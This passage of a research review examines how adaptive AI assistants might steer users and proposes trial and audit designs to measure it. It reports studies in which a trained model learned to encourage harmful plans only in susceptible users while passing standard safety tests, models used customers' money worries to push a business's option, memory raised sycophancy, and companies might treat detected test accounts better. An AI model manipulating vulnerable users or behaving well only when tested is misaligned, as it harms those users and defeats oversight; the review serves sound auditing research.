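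The effect is easy to find if researchers know which way the assistant pushes each person. They can count the choices that match the push, and they need only about 390 people per group to detect a rise from 50 to 60 per cent. But they have to know which way the assistant would have pushed the people in the comparison group, who never used it. Conlon and Schwardmann could do this because they asked all participants beforehand which way they were leaning. It would be much harder if the direction depended on a remark the user made in the third session.

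### Training a model on users who can be swayed

The 2 per cent in the insurance example matches an experiment with simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI added real ratings of this type to GPT-4o's training in 2025.

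In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a problem such as gambling, smoking or theft. Another AI model wrote the users' messages, and a copy of Llama rated the chatbot's replies as the user would. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds of training to encourage the harmful behaviour.

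The researchers then made only some users susceptible, while the rest rewarded sound advice. A short profile contained clues about which users were susceptible, for example by describing someone as inclined to follow suggestions without questioning them. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving the others sound advice.

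Standard safety tests didn't detect this. Williams and colleagues ran two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, and models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as before training. When only 2 per cent of the users in training were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's. The tests use material such as quiz questions, poems and unfinished sentences, so they don't contain the cues that set off the harmful replies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm.

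The model could also target susceptible users without a revealing profile. In one variation, half of the users were susceptible, but all opening messages came from the same set, so the only clues were in how users responded. The model behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with others. In another variation, the only clue was a favourite colour, and the model learned to treat people who liked red as susceptible. Removing words such as "gullible" from stored profiles would therefore not be enough to prevent this targeting.

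However, the model relied on those profiles to target a 2 per cent minority precisely. If it had only the conversation to go on and made errors at the same rates, then out of 10,000 users it would harm 150 of the 200 susceptible ones and 1,960 of the others, which would be much easier to notice. But Williams and colleagues expect the error rates to change when susceptible users are rarer.

The researchers also decided that some users would reward bad advice, so their experiment shows what training can produce if such users exist and the model can recognise them, but not how many real users do this. They found similar harmful behaviour after training Google's Gemma 2 models. Nobody seems to have repeated the targeting experiment with real users, and doing so would be hard to justify ethically.

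### Using a customer's problems to sell

The closest later work, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested existing models instead of training new ones. It gave 15 models hidden instructions from a business to promote an option they would not otherwise have recommended. In one case, a customer short of money asked an airline's assistant whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without the hidden instructions, the assistant recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When told to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as the reason to take it.

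Jiang and colleagues compared customers who disclosed a weakness with otherwise identical customers who said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. They measured how much more often the hidden goal led a model to use the disclosure as a sales argument, then subtracted the corresponding increase for the matched customers. Across nine models that anyone can download, the difference was 6.7 percentage points for anxiety and 10.4 for money trouble. Of all 15 models, 12 exploited at least one of these weaknesses. GPT-6.1-sol was an exception, promoting the business's choice in at most 2.1 per cent of replies.

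The basic instruction was only to get the customer to take one option. It didn't mention vulnerable people, yet the treatment differed depending on what the customer had disclosed. The business supplied the goal and each test was a single reply, so this doesn't replicate the training result. The tests also involved no real customers, who might have ignored the advice.

### A program that learned to steer people

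Some evidence comes from real people doing much simpler tasks. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, first trained a neural network to imitate the choices of 484 people in an earlier study. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the imitation, which allowed far more training than would have been possible with people. Then 157 new participants played against the adversary online.

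Participants repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to make people choose one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. Participants chose the target 70 per cent of the time.

In simulations, the adversary placed rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that one. Some players tried the other square, got nothing and went back to the target. The adversary then placed a reward on the other square, which they had just left.

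Someone who checked only the totals would have concluded that the game was fair, because each side had 25 rewards. The game steered players entirely through the timing of those rewards. Averaging across players could also have hidden the steering. If the target had been the left square for half of the players and the right square for the rest, the overall share choosing left would have been about 50 per cent.

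The adversary also needed a good model of the player. An adversary trained against the model that imitated human players led that model to make the target choice 76 per cent of the time, but one trained against a standard learning algorithm did so only 58 per cent of the time.

In another task, people had to press a key for a common shape and not press it for a rare one. The adversary ordered the shapes to cause mistakes. People made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This is evidence of a weakness that people share rather than of adaptation, because the adversary set the order without using each person's responses.

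The third task was a ten-round investment game. The player could send money to the adversary, which received three times that amount and chose how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut repayments sharply once it had gained the player's trust. Another, trained to equalise earnings, reduced the gap between its earnings and the player's. Adaptation can therefore help people as well as exploit them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that people made more accurate decisions when a program adapted its help to the situation and to how much they liked to think problems through.

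It isn't clear how much the adaptation contributed in the squares game. Dezfouli and colleagues compared the 70 per cent with an assumed baseline of 50 per cent, and had no comparison group whose adversary ignored the player's choices. Players also had no prior reason to prefer either square. Someone who already has a firm opinion about insurance would probably be harder to steer.

### Conversation history and stored profiles

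Commercial assistants can treat users differently without being trained to target them. Many keep a short profile of each user and add it to the model's instructions at the start of a new conversation. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects the replies.

For two weeks, 38 US students asked a chatbot everyday questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from online posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models answered with no background, with a student's full conversation history, or with a profile summarising it. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

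| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with full history (points) | Change with profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, but the full history did not, so the large increases in the last column may come partly from that instruction. Some of the history's effect may also have little to do with the user, since adding unrelated conversations of the same length raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference.

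When the models explained political topics, however, the history brought explanations closer to a student's own views only if the model had correctly inferred those views. Students rated the match on a four-point scale, and it improved by a quarter to half a point. As in the example of effects that cancel out, the same feature would move explanations to the left for one student and to the right for another, so a test that measured only the average political slant could miss these shifts.

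Summarising a conversation can make sycophancy worse by recording what the user said and dropping the assistant's correction. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recalling Too Well*, using invented conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief. They counted how often a model switched to the user's mistaken answer on questions it had answered correctly without any background. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7 per cent of the time with the full conversation, and 18 to 41 per cent of the time with three commercial memory systems. On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1 per cent to between 2.6 and 3.7 per cent.

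The rate also depended on what the user said last. With Mem0, one of the memory systems, it was 42 per cent when the user had kept a moral view that the assistant challenged, and 7 per cent when the user had admitted the mistake. With accurate memories, models correctly answered 72 to 87 per cent of the moral questions they had originally got wrong. Memory therefore makes a model's answers depend more on what the user has said, which is good or bad depending on whether the user was right.

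A single false memory from a user can make an assistant more likely to give a wrong answer. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a user's mistaken memory, such as having learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, before a factual question. This raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of misleading answers from 24.3 to 52.3 per cent.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest failure rates, with a median of 97.8 per cent across 18 models. But the researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a failure if any of three attempts produced a sycophantic reply. The figure shows that the weakness is widespread, but it doesn't measure how often everyday replies are sycophantic.

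### From the model's replies to the user's choices

All these memory tests measure what models write. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Zewe quotes Jain's warning that long-term users may end up in an echo chamber they can't escape. The study didn't test this, because the students never received the personal advice and nobody measured whether their views changed. Akbulut and colleagues found that even the number of manipulative tactics in a model's replies poorly predicted how many people changed their minds.

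Kirk and colleagues tested chatbot memory on people for a month and found no detectable effect on emotional or social health. This doesn't contradict the tests of model output, since a chatbot can agree too readily with someone about a moral question without making them lonelier. The result is also an average, so memory could have helped some people and harmed others.

Opposite effects would make health scores more spread out in the group whose chatbot had a memory, but the difference could be tiny. If memory raised half of the scores by 0.2 standard deviations and lowered the other half by the same amount, regardless of how healthy people were to begin with, the spread would grow by only about 2 per cent. A trial of 2,000 people would probably be too small to detect that.

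## Trial designs for assistants that adapt over many sessions

An adaptive assistant's replies depend partly on the user, so researchers can't assign those replies at random. They can instead randomise something that shapes the replies, such as whether the assistant has a memory, whose history it contains, or which product the assistant promotes. Most existing examples come from exercise and health apps rather than chatbots.

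### Turning memory on or off

Researchers can randomly give some people an assistant with memory and others the same assistant without it, as Kirk and colleagues did for a month. The difference in outcomes between the groups is the total effect of memory, which includes the effects of both better service and any steering of users.

*Learning User Preferences Through Interaction for Long-Term Collaboration* (Mehri, Kargupta et al., 2026) tested assistant memory on 100 simulated users. Each had three preferences about the assistant's behaviour, such as putting the main points at the end, and worked through 20 problems from each of five problem sets, one per session. Memory generally led to more correct answers, shorter conversations and fewer reminders from the user, with the largest gains in early sessions. But the simulated users ignored any help that didn't match their preferences, so remembering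 those preferences was bound to help. Memory also improved collaboration in a study of 19 real people over three sessions.

An assistant without memory can still respond to cues in the current conversation. When Pulipaka and colleagues emptied the memory of five models, an AI judge still rated an average of about 30 per cent of test cases as sycophantic. Some of these may be false positives, because the judge was given the memories even when the model was not.

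Memory also lengthens the model's input, which can change its replies whatever the memory contains. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) therefore includes tests with neutral text and with a profile containing only demographic facts. A trial with people could fill the comparison group's memory with irrelevant text.

### Freezing an assistant that learns

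An assistant can also learn which of its actions work. To isolate the effect of this learning, researchers compare a version that keeps learning with one whose rules stay fixed. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups for 60 days. The first group got no messages, the second got random messages, and the third got messages chosen by fixed rules based on a survey about what stopped them exercising. For the fourth group, an algorithm learned which messages to send and when.

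| Learning group compared with | Extra steps a day, month 1 | Extra steps a day, month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 |
| Fixed rules | 238 | 135 |

All the messages came from the same bank of 155, so the learning group's lead over the fixed group must come from which messages people received and when. By the second month, that lead could be due to chance. The figures cover only the 7,711 people who met the study's criteria and had enough data. They made up 59 per cent of each of the learning and fixed groups but 55 per cent of the group without messages, so missing data is less of a concern when comparing the first two groups than when comparing either with the third.

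A chatbot writes new replies instead of choosing from a fixed set, so a learning version could differ from a fixed one in many ways at once. Researchers could limit both to the same list of tactics. They would also have to decide what to freeze in the fixed version, because a chatbot can still adapt through its memory after its training has ended. If the learning version learns from all its users, one user's reactions change what others see. A trial with 1,000 people is then closer to one test of an algorithm than to 1,000 separate tests, so researchers would need several groups of users, each with its own copy of the assistant.

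A learning algorithm may also appear to adapt to individuals when it is only reacting to chance. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, tested for this in HeartSteps, an app whose algorithm decided five times a day whether to suggest some activity. For 18 of the 63 users with enough data, the algorithm consistently forecast that suggestions would help, or that they wouldn't. The researchers then simulated each user 500 times, assuming suggestions had no effect, and reran the algorithm. For 13 of the 18, the simulations almost never produced such a consistent pattern, but for the other five it could have been chance. Only someone who can rerun the algorithm can do this test, which usually means the company.

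A learning algorithm may add little when a language model already tailors the messages. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), 54 people rated 941 messages. Messages personalised by a language model scored about 3.8 to 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.6 to 2.8 for the others, and adding a learning algorithm to the language model made no clear difference. However, people can rate a message highly without exercising more.

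*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a longer, planned trial that will follow 150 heart patients for about 36 weeks, with a learning algorithm switched on for half of them. Before it starts learning, the app will record at least a week of normal activity and then send suggestions at random.

### Whether personalised nudges wear off

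*Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a nudge that used AI to put a participant's face on a fitter person's body. Each day, participants watched one of these videos before doing as many crunches as they could, and another before holding a wall sit for as long as possible. A comparison group exercised without videos.

In the fourth and final week, the video group had improved since the first day by 28 percentage points more than the comparison group on crunches and 31 points more on wall-sits. However, the videos' effect on the rate of improvement began to fade after about two weeks. By the final week the two groups were improving at about the same rate, so the videos had apparently stopped widening the gap.

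Only 15 of the 31 participants remained at the end. In the comparison group, those who stayed had been more motivated at the start than those who left, which probably made the videos look less effective than they were. But with so few people left, one or two unusual participants could change the result.

Participants also complained that the videos were repetitive. An adaptive assistant could replace a message that had stopped working, so its influence might last longer. The learning group's lead in the Fitbit trial did shrink in the second month, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance. A trial of an adaptive assistant should therefore last well beyond two weeks.

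### Giving users an assistant adapted to someone else

If an assistant with memory persuades more people than one without, it may have learned what sways each person or found tactics that work on nearly everyone. A yoked control can separate these explanations. Researchers pair each user in the control group with another person and give the user an assistant adapted to that person. The assistants in both groups then have the same amount of prior experience, but only those in the other group have adapted to their current users.

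Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, ran a version of this test on 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages that invited a model to agree with an invented person when it shouldn't. Adding that person's profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Adding someone else's profile made little difference.

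A borrowed history can itself affect sycophancy, though. Long personal conversations raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when they came from a different person, while a long conversation about science and maths lowered it by 1.5 points. A yoked control would therefore hide any sycophancy that personal conversation causes regardless of whose it is.

A poor match can also put real people off. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people six charity appeals and let them divide a real ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some appeals matched the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some matched a very different person, and some were generic. Mismatched appeals did worse in the first experiment, and matched appeals did better in the second.

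Suppose a generic assistant persuades 50 per cent of users, a matched one 52 per cent and a mismatched one 45 per cent. The matched assistant beats the mismatched one by 7 points, but it beats the generic one by only 2, which is the gain from adaptation. The trial therefore needs a group that uses the generic assistant.

An assistant given another user's entire memory might ask about that person's divorce, which would reveal the experiment and breach that person's privacy. Researchers could instead keep each user's own facts in the memory and take from the other user's only what the assistant had learned about persuasion, for example that the other person responds more to warnings than to discounts.

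### Drawing a random target for every decision

Researchers can measure which way an assistant pushes people by choosing its target at random, as in the book experiments. Over many sessions, they can draw a new target for every decision and count how often the user's choice matches it.

An assistant that has no influence will produce 50 per cent agreement on average if each of two options is equally likely to be the target, however strong the user's tastes are. For example, someone who picks the cheaper kettle 80 per cent of the time will agree with the target 80 per cent of the time when it is the cheaper kettle and 20 per cent when it is the other one, which averages 50 per cent. Pushes in opposite directions also no longer cancel out, because each is measured against its own target.

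Repeated targets can also help identify which users are affected. Suppose, as in the insurance example, that an assistant raises the chance of choosing the target from 50 to 80 per cent for only 2 per cent of users. If 1,000 users each make 24 decisions, the trial would detect the small rise in average agreement less than half the time. But an unaffected user has less than one chance in 1,000 of agreeing with the target at least 20 times, while a susceptible user has a 46 per cent chance. About nine of the 20 susceptible users would agree that often, along with perhaps one of the other 980.

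This design measures what an assistant can do when researchers give it a target. It can't show what a commercial assistant is optimized for, and it would miss one optimized only to prolong conversations. No published trial seems to have used randomly assigned targets with a chatbot over several weeks.

### Changing behaviour from session to session

A micro-randomised trial repeatedly randomises what each person receives. In the trial analysed in *Personalizing digital mental health*, people received a randomly chosen type of text message, or none, on each of 60 days. Three hours later, they rated their mood.

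In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) studied 25 psychotherapy students who practised on AI-simulated patients for five weeks. After each session, the software randomly chose one of four review exercises, which combined AI feedback or no feedback with questions about either the whole session or particular replies. Students rated AI feedback with questions about particular replies 1.29 points higher on a seven-point scale than no feedback with questions about the whole session (95 per cent interval 0.29 to 2.29).

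Repeated randomisation lets such a small study detect an effect, but students gave ratings after only 91 of the 171 sessions. The exercise they liked best also led them to use strong questions less in the next practice session, so it may not have taught them the most.

Statisticians call the quantity that these trials estimate the causal excursion effect. For session t, it is

E[Y_t(A_1, …, A_{t−1}, 1) − Y_t(A_1, …, A_{t−1}, 0)]

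Y_t is the outcome soon after the session, and A_1 to A_{t−1} are the versions the person actually got in earlier sessions. The final 1 or 0 is the version in this session, and E is the average across people. The formula changes only the version in the current session and leaves each person's past as it was.

Randomly varying a chatbot's warmth from day to day measures a short-term effect. Suppose a warm session makes a user chat for 5 minutes longer that day and 3 minutes longer the next day, and the chatbot is warm on a random half of days. Comparing warm days with the others gives 5 minutes, because the previous day is equally likely to have been warm in both cases. A chatbot that was warm every day would add 8 minutes a day. Researchers can find the additional 3 minutes by comparing the days after warm sessions with the days after other sessions, but neither comparison would capture the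 effect of trust that takes a month to build.

Effects can also carry over through the assistant's memory. Bensal and colleagues found that with Zep, a commercial memory system, models adopted a user's mistaken moral view 24.8 per cent of the time if the assistant had supported it earlier and 15.7 per cent if the assistant had criticised it. A session randomly assigned to be sycophantic could therefore make later sessions more sycophantic.

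Comparing single messages can miss some effects of tailoring. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), 90 people rated messages encouraging exercise, some tailored to their personality. Tailoring had no detectable effect on ratings of individual messages, but people who saw a larger share of tailored messages rated the messages overall as more personal and appropriate.

The review *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* therefore presents micro-randomised trials as a complement to ordinary trials. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing a design, recommends micro-randomised trials for effects over hours. For effects over months, it recommends a sequential trial known as a SMART, which re-randomises people much less often. A SMART would be better suited to studying slow steering. For example, people could use one version of an assistant for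 a month, then be randomly assigned to keep it or switch to another.

### Auditing with simulated users

Researchers can test a commercial assistant from outside by opening accounts for simulated users who differ in only one trait, such as whether they mention being in debt. If the accounts otherwise send the same messages, a consistent difference in the replies must come from that trait. Jiang and colleagues compared single replies this way.

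If simulated users respond to what the assistant writes, the conversations in matched accounts become less alike over many sessions. Researchers can prevent this by fixing all the users' messages in advance, but then a user may ignore a direct question from the assistant or ask something it has already answered. If researchers let the simulated users respond freely, they need many pairs of accounts to distinguish the effect of the trait from chance.

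Simulated users also differ from real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. On a 100-point index of how closely behaviour and ratings matched those of real people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their information too early and rarely protested when the assistant made mistakes. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating people.

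The choice of simulator also affects the results. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) varied only the model playing the customer, and the assistant's success rate ranged from 67 to 76 per cent. On tasks where the assistant had failed in all five simulated attempts, it succeeded with 31 per cent of real US participants. Some of this gap is expected, because an assistant can fail a difficult but achievable task five times in a row by chance.

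Simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 12 points for speakers of Standard American English. An audit could therefore miss poor treatment of the groups its simulators imitate badly.

These errors matter less if the audit measures only what the assistant writes. Measuring steering by what a simulated customer buys would be much riskier, because an overly cooperative customer may accept almost any recommendation.

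### A worked trial of a shopping assistant

A single trial could combine several of these designs. Suppose researchers recruit 5,000 adults to use a shopping assistant for eight weeks. Participants make three purchases a week, each a choice between two products. At the end, a draw decides which eight of their 24 chosen products they receive. They can also use the assistant for anything else as much as they like, for no extra pay.

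For each purchase, software picks one of the two products at random as the target. In a third of the pairs, the products are identical except that one costs $3 more, so the cheaper one is the right choice. The researchers randomly assign 1,000 people to each of five groups.

| Group | Memory between sessions | What the assistant promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | No assistant | Nothing |
| Honest assistant | The user's own | Nothing |
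| Promotion without memory | None | The target |
| Promotion with own memory | The user's facts, and notes on which arguments sway them | The target |
| Promotion with borrowed memory | The user's facts, and notes on which arguments sway someone else | The target |

Before the first session, people write down what they want from each type of product and how much time they want to spend with the assistant. Every Sunday, they predict their use for the coming week and earn a small reward for accuracy. From week five, a random half of each assistant group can set a time limit for the following day. The researchers also offer everyone a pointless restriction, such as a ban on changing the app's colours, to see how many people accept any restriction they are offered.

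After week eight but before the draw, people can swap any product for the other in its pair, at the original prices. Before they can swap, the researchers tell a random half of them which products the assistant promoted and correct any misleading claims.

Everyone then spends two weeks without the assistant. For the next four weeks, all the assistant groups get the honest version with an empty memory. At the end, everyone repeats six of the earlier paired choices, this time on a plain search page.

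| Result | What it would mean | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the target is above 50% with promotion but no memory | The assistant steers choices | People already preferred those products |
| Agreement is higher with own memory than without memory | Stored information makes steering stronger | General persuasiveness explains all of the steering |
| Agreement is higher with own memory than with borrowed memory, and borrowed memory does no worse than none | The assistant has learned what sways the individual | It has only learned tactics that work on everyone |
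| The lead from own memory grows over eight weeks | Steering improves with experience | The lead comes only from early novelty |
| Far more people than expected by chance agree at least 20 times | Some users are heavily affected | Everyone is affected slightly |
| People overpay more often than with the honest assistant | Steering costs them money | The assistant only moves people between equally good products |
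| Use exceeds predictions, and access to limits reduces it | People probably overuse the assistant | They use it more only because they like it more than expected |
| People swap promoted products more often if they learn about the promotion | Some choices depended on hiding it | People simply changed their minds |
| People still favour old targets after the break | Steering has lasting effects | It works only during the conversation |

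The search page and the honest assistant don't promote anything, so agreement in those groups should be close to 50 per cent. A clear departure from that figure would suggest a fault in the randomisation or scoring. With 1,000 people per group, the trial could detect a gap in agreement of about two percentage points between any two groups.

If people in all the assistant groups exceed their predictions by the same amount, they may have expected to be busier. If people whose assistant has memory exceed theirs by more than those whose assistant doesn't, that would suggest that adaptation leads to overuse. The trial measures purchases and time spent separately, so it could find steering without overuse, or the reverse.

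Use after access returns is harder to interpret. If people who had the promoting assistant with their own memory use the honest version more than others do, they may have formed a habit or come to trust the assistant. Their predictions and how much they say they want to use it would help distinguish these explanations, but not conclusively.

### Access, consent and detection

A company might update its model halfway through a trial. If everyone starts on the same day, researchers can't distinguish the effects of an update in week five from the effects of four weeks of learning. Starting half the participants four weeks later would separate the two, because these people would get the update in their first week. Researchers can avoid updates by running a downloadable model, as Kirk and colleagues did, but then they are studying their own assistant instead of a commercial one.

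Warning participants about promoted products puts them on their guard, but without a warning they can't consent to the main risk. Researchers could tell everyone that some assistants promote products, without saying which, and let people withdraw their data after a full explanation. The groups would then be equally suspicious, so comparing them would still be fair, although the assistants might steer people less than they would in ordinary use.

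The trial could most easily harm susceptible people, but excluding them would remove the effect it is meant to measure. In the shopping trial, researchers could limit the loss on each purchase to a few dollars, exclude topics such as debt and health, and stop promoting products to anyone whose losses reached a set amount. Similar limits wouldn't contain the harm from encouraging someone to gamble, so researchers should test that only on simulated users.

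Companies may recognise simulated users and treat them better, much as Volkswagen's software reduced its cars' emissions when it detected a test. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers were more polite and asked more questions than real ones. A batch of new accounts sending similar messages would also stand out. To check for special treatment, researchers could compare the replies to simulated users with those in conversations donated by real users. Automated accounts may also break a company's terms of service, so the company could close them.

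People in the EU have a legal right to a copy of their personal data and can pass their chat histories on to researchers. But many participants don't share their records, as the ChatGPT deactivation study found. Chat histories also contain details about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part. Software on the participant's own device could reduce this problem by extracting only what the study needs, such as whether a reply recommended a product.

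The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines for research on risks to society. Rules that took effect in October 2025 mention the results of A/B tests as an example of such data. The law covers an assistant only if the European Commission has designated it as one of these services. It gives researchers no right to run experiments, so they couldn't randomise the assistant's memory themselves. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to do so, but it gives other researchers no such power.

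Outside researchers therefore need the company's cooperation to run experiments on a commercial assistant. Meta helped recruit participants for the 2020 deactivation experiments, and OpenAI worked with MIT on a month-long trial, but a company can refuse a study that might embarrass it. It would be more useful for a company to commit to letting an independent team switch memory on or off at random for users who consent, keep the same model running until the trial ends, and publish the result whatever it is.
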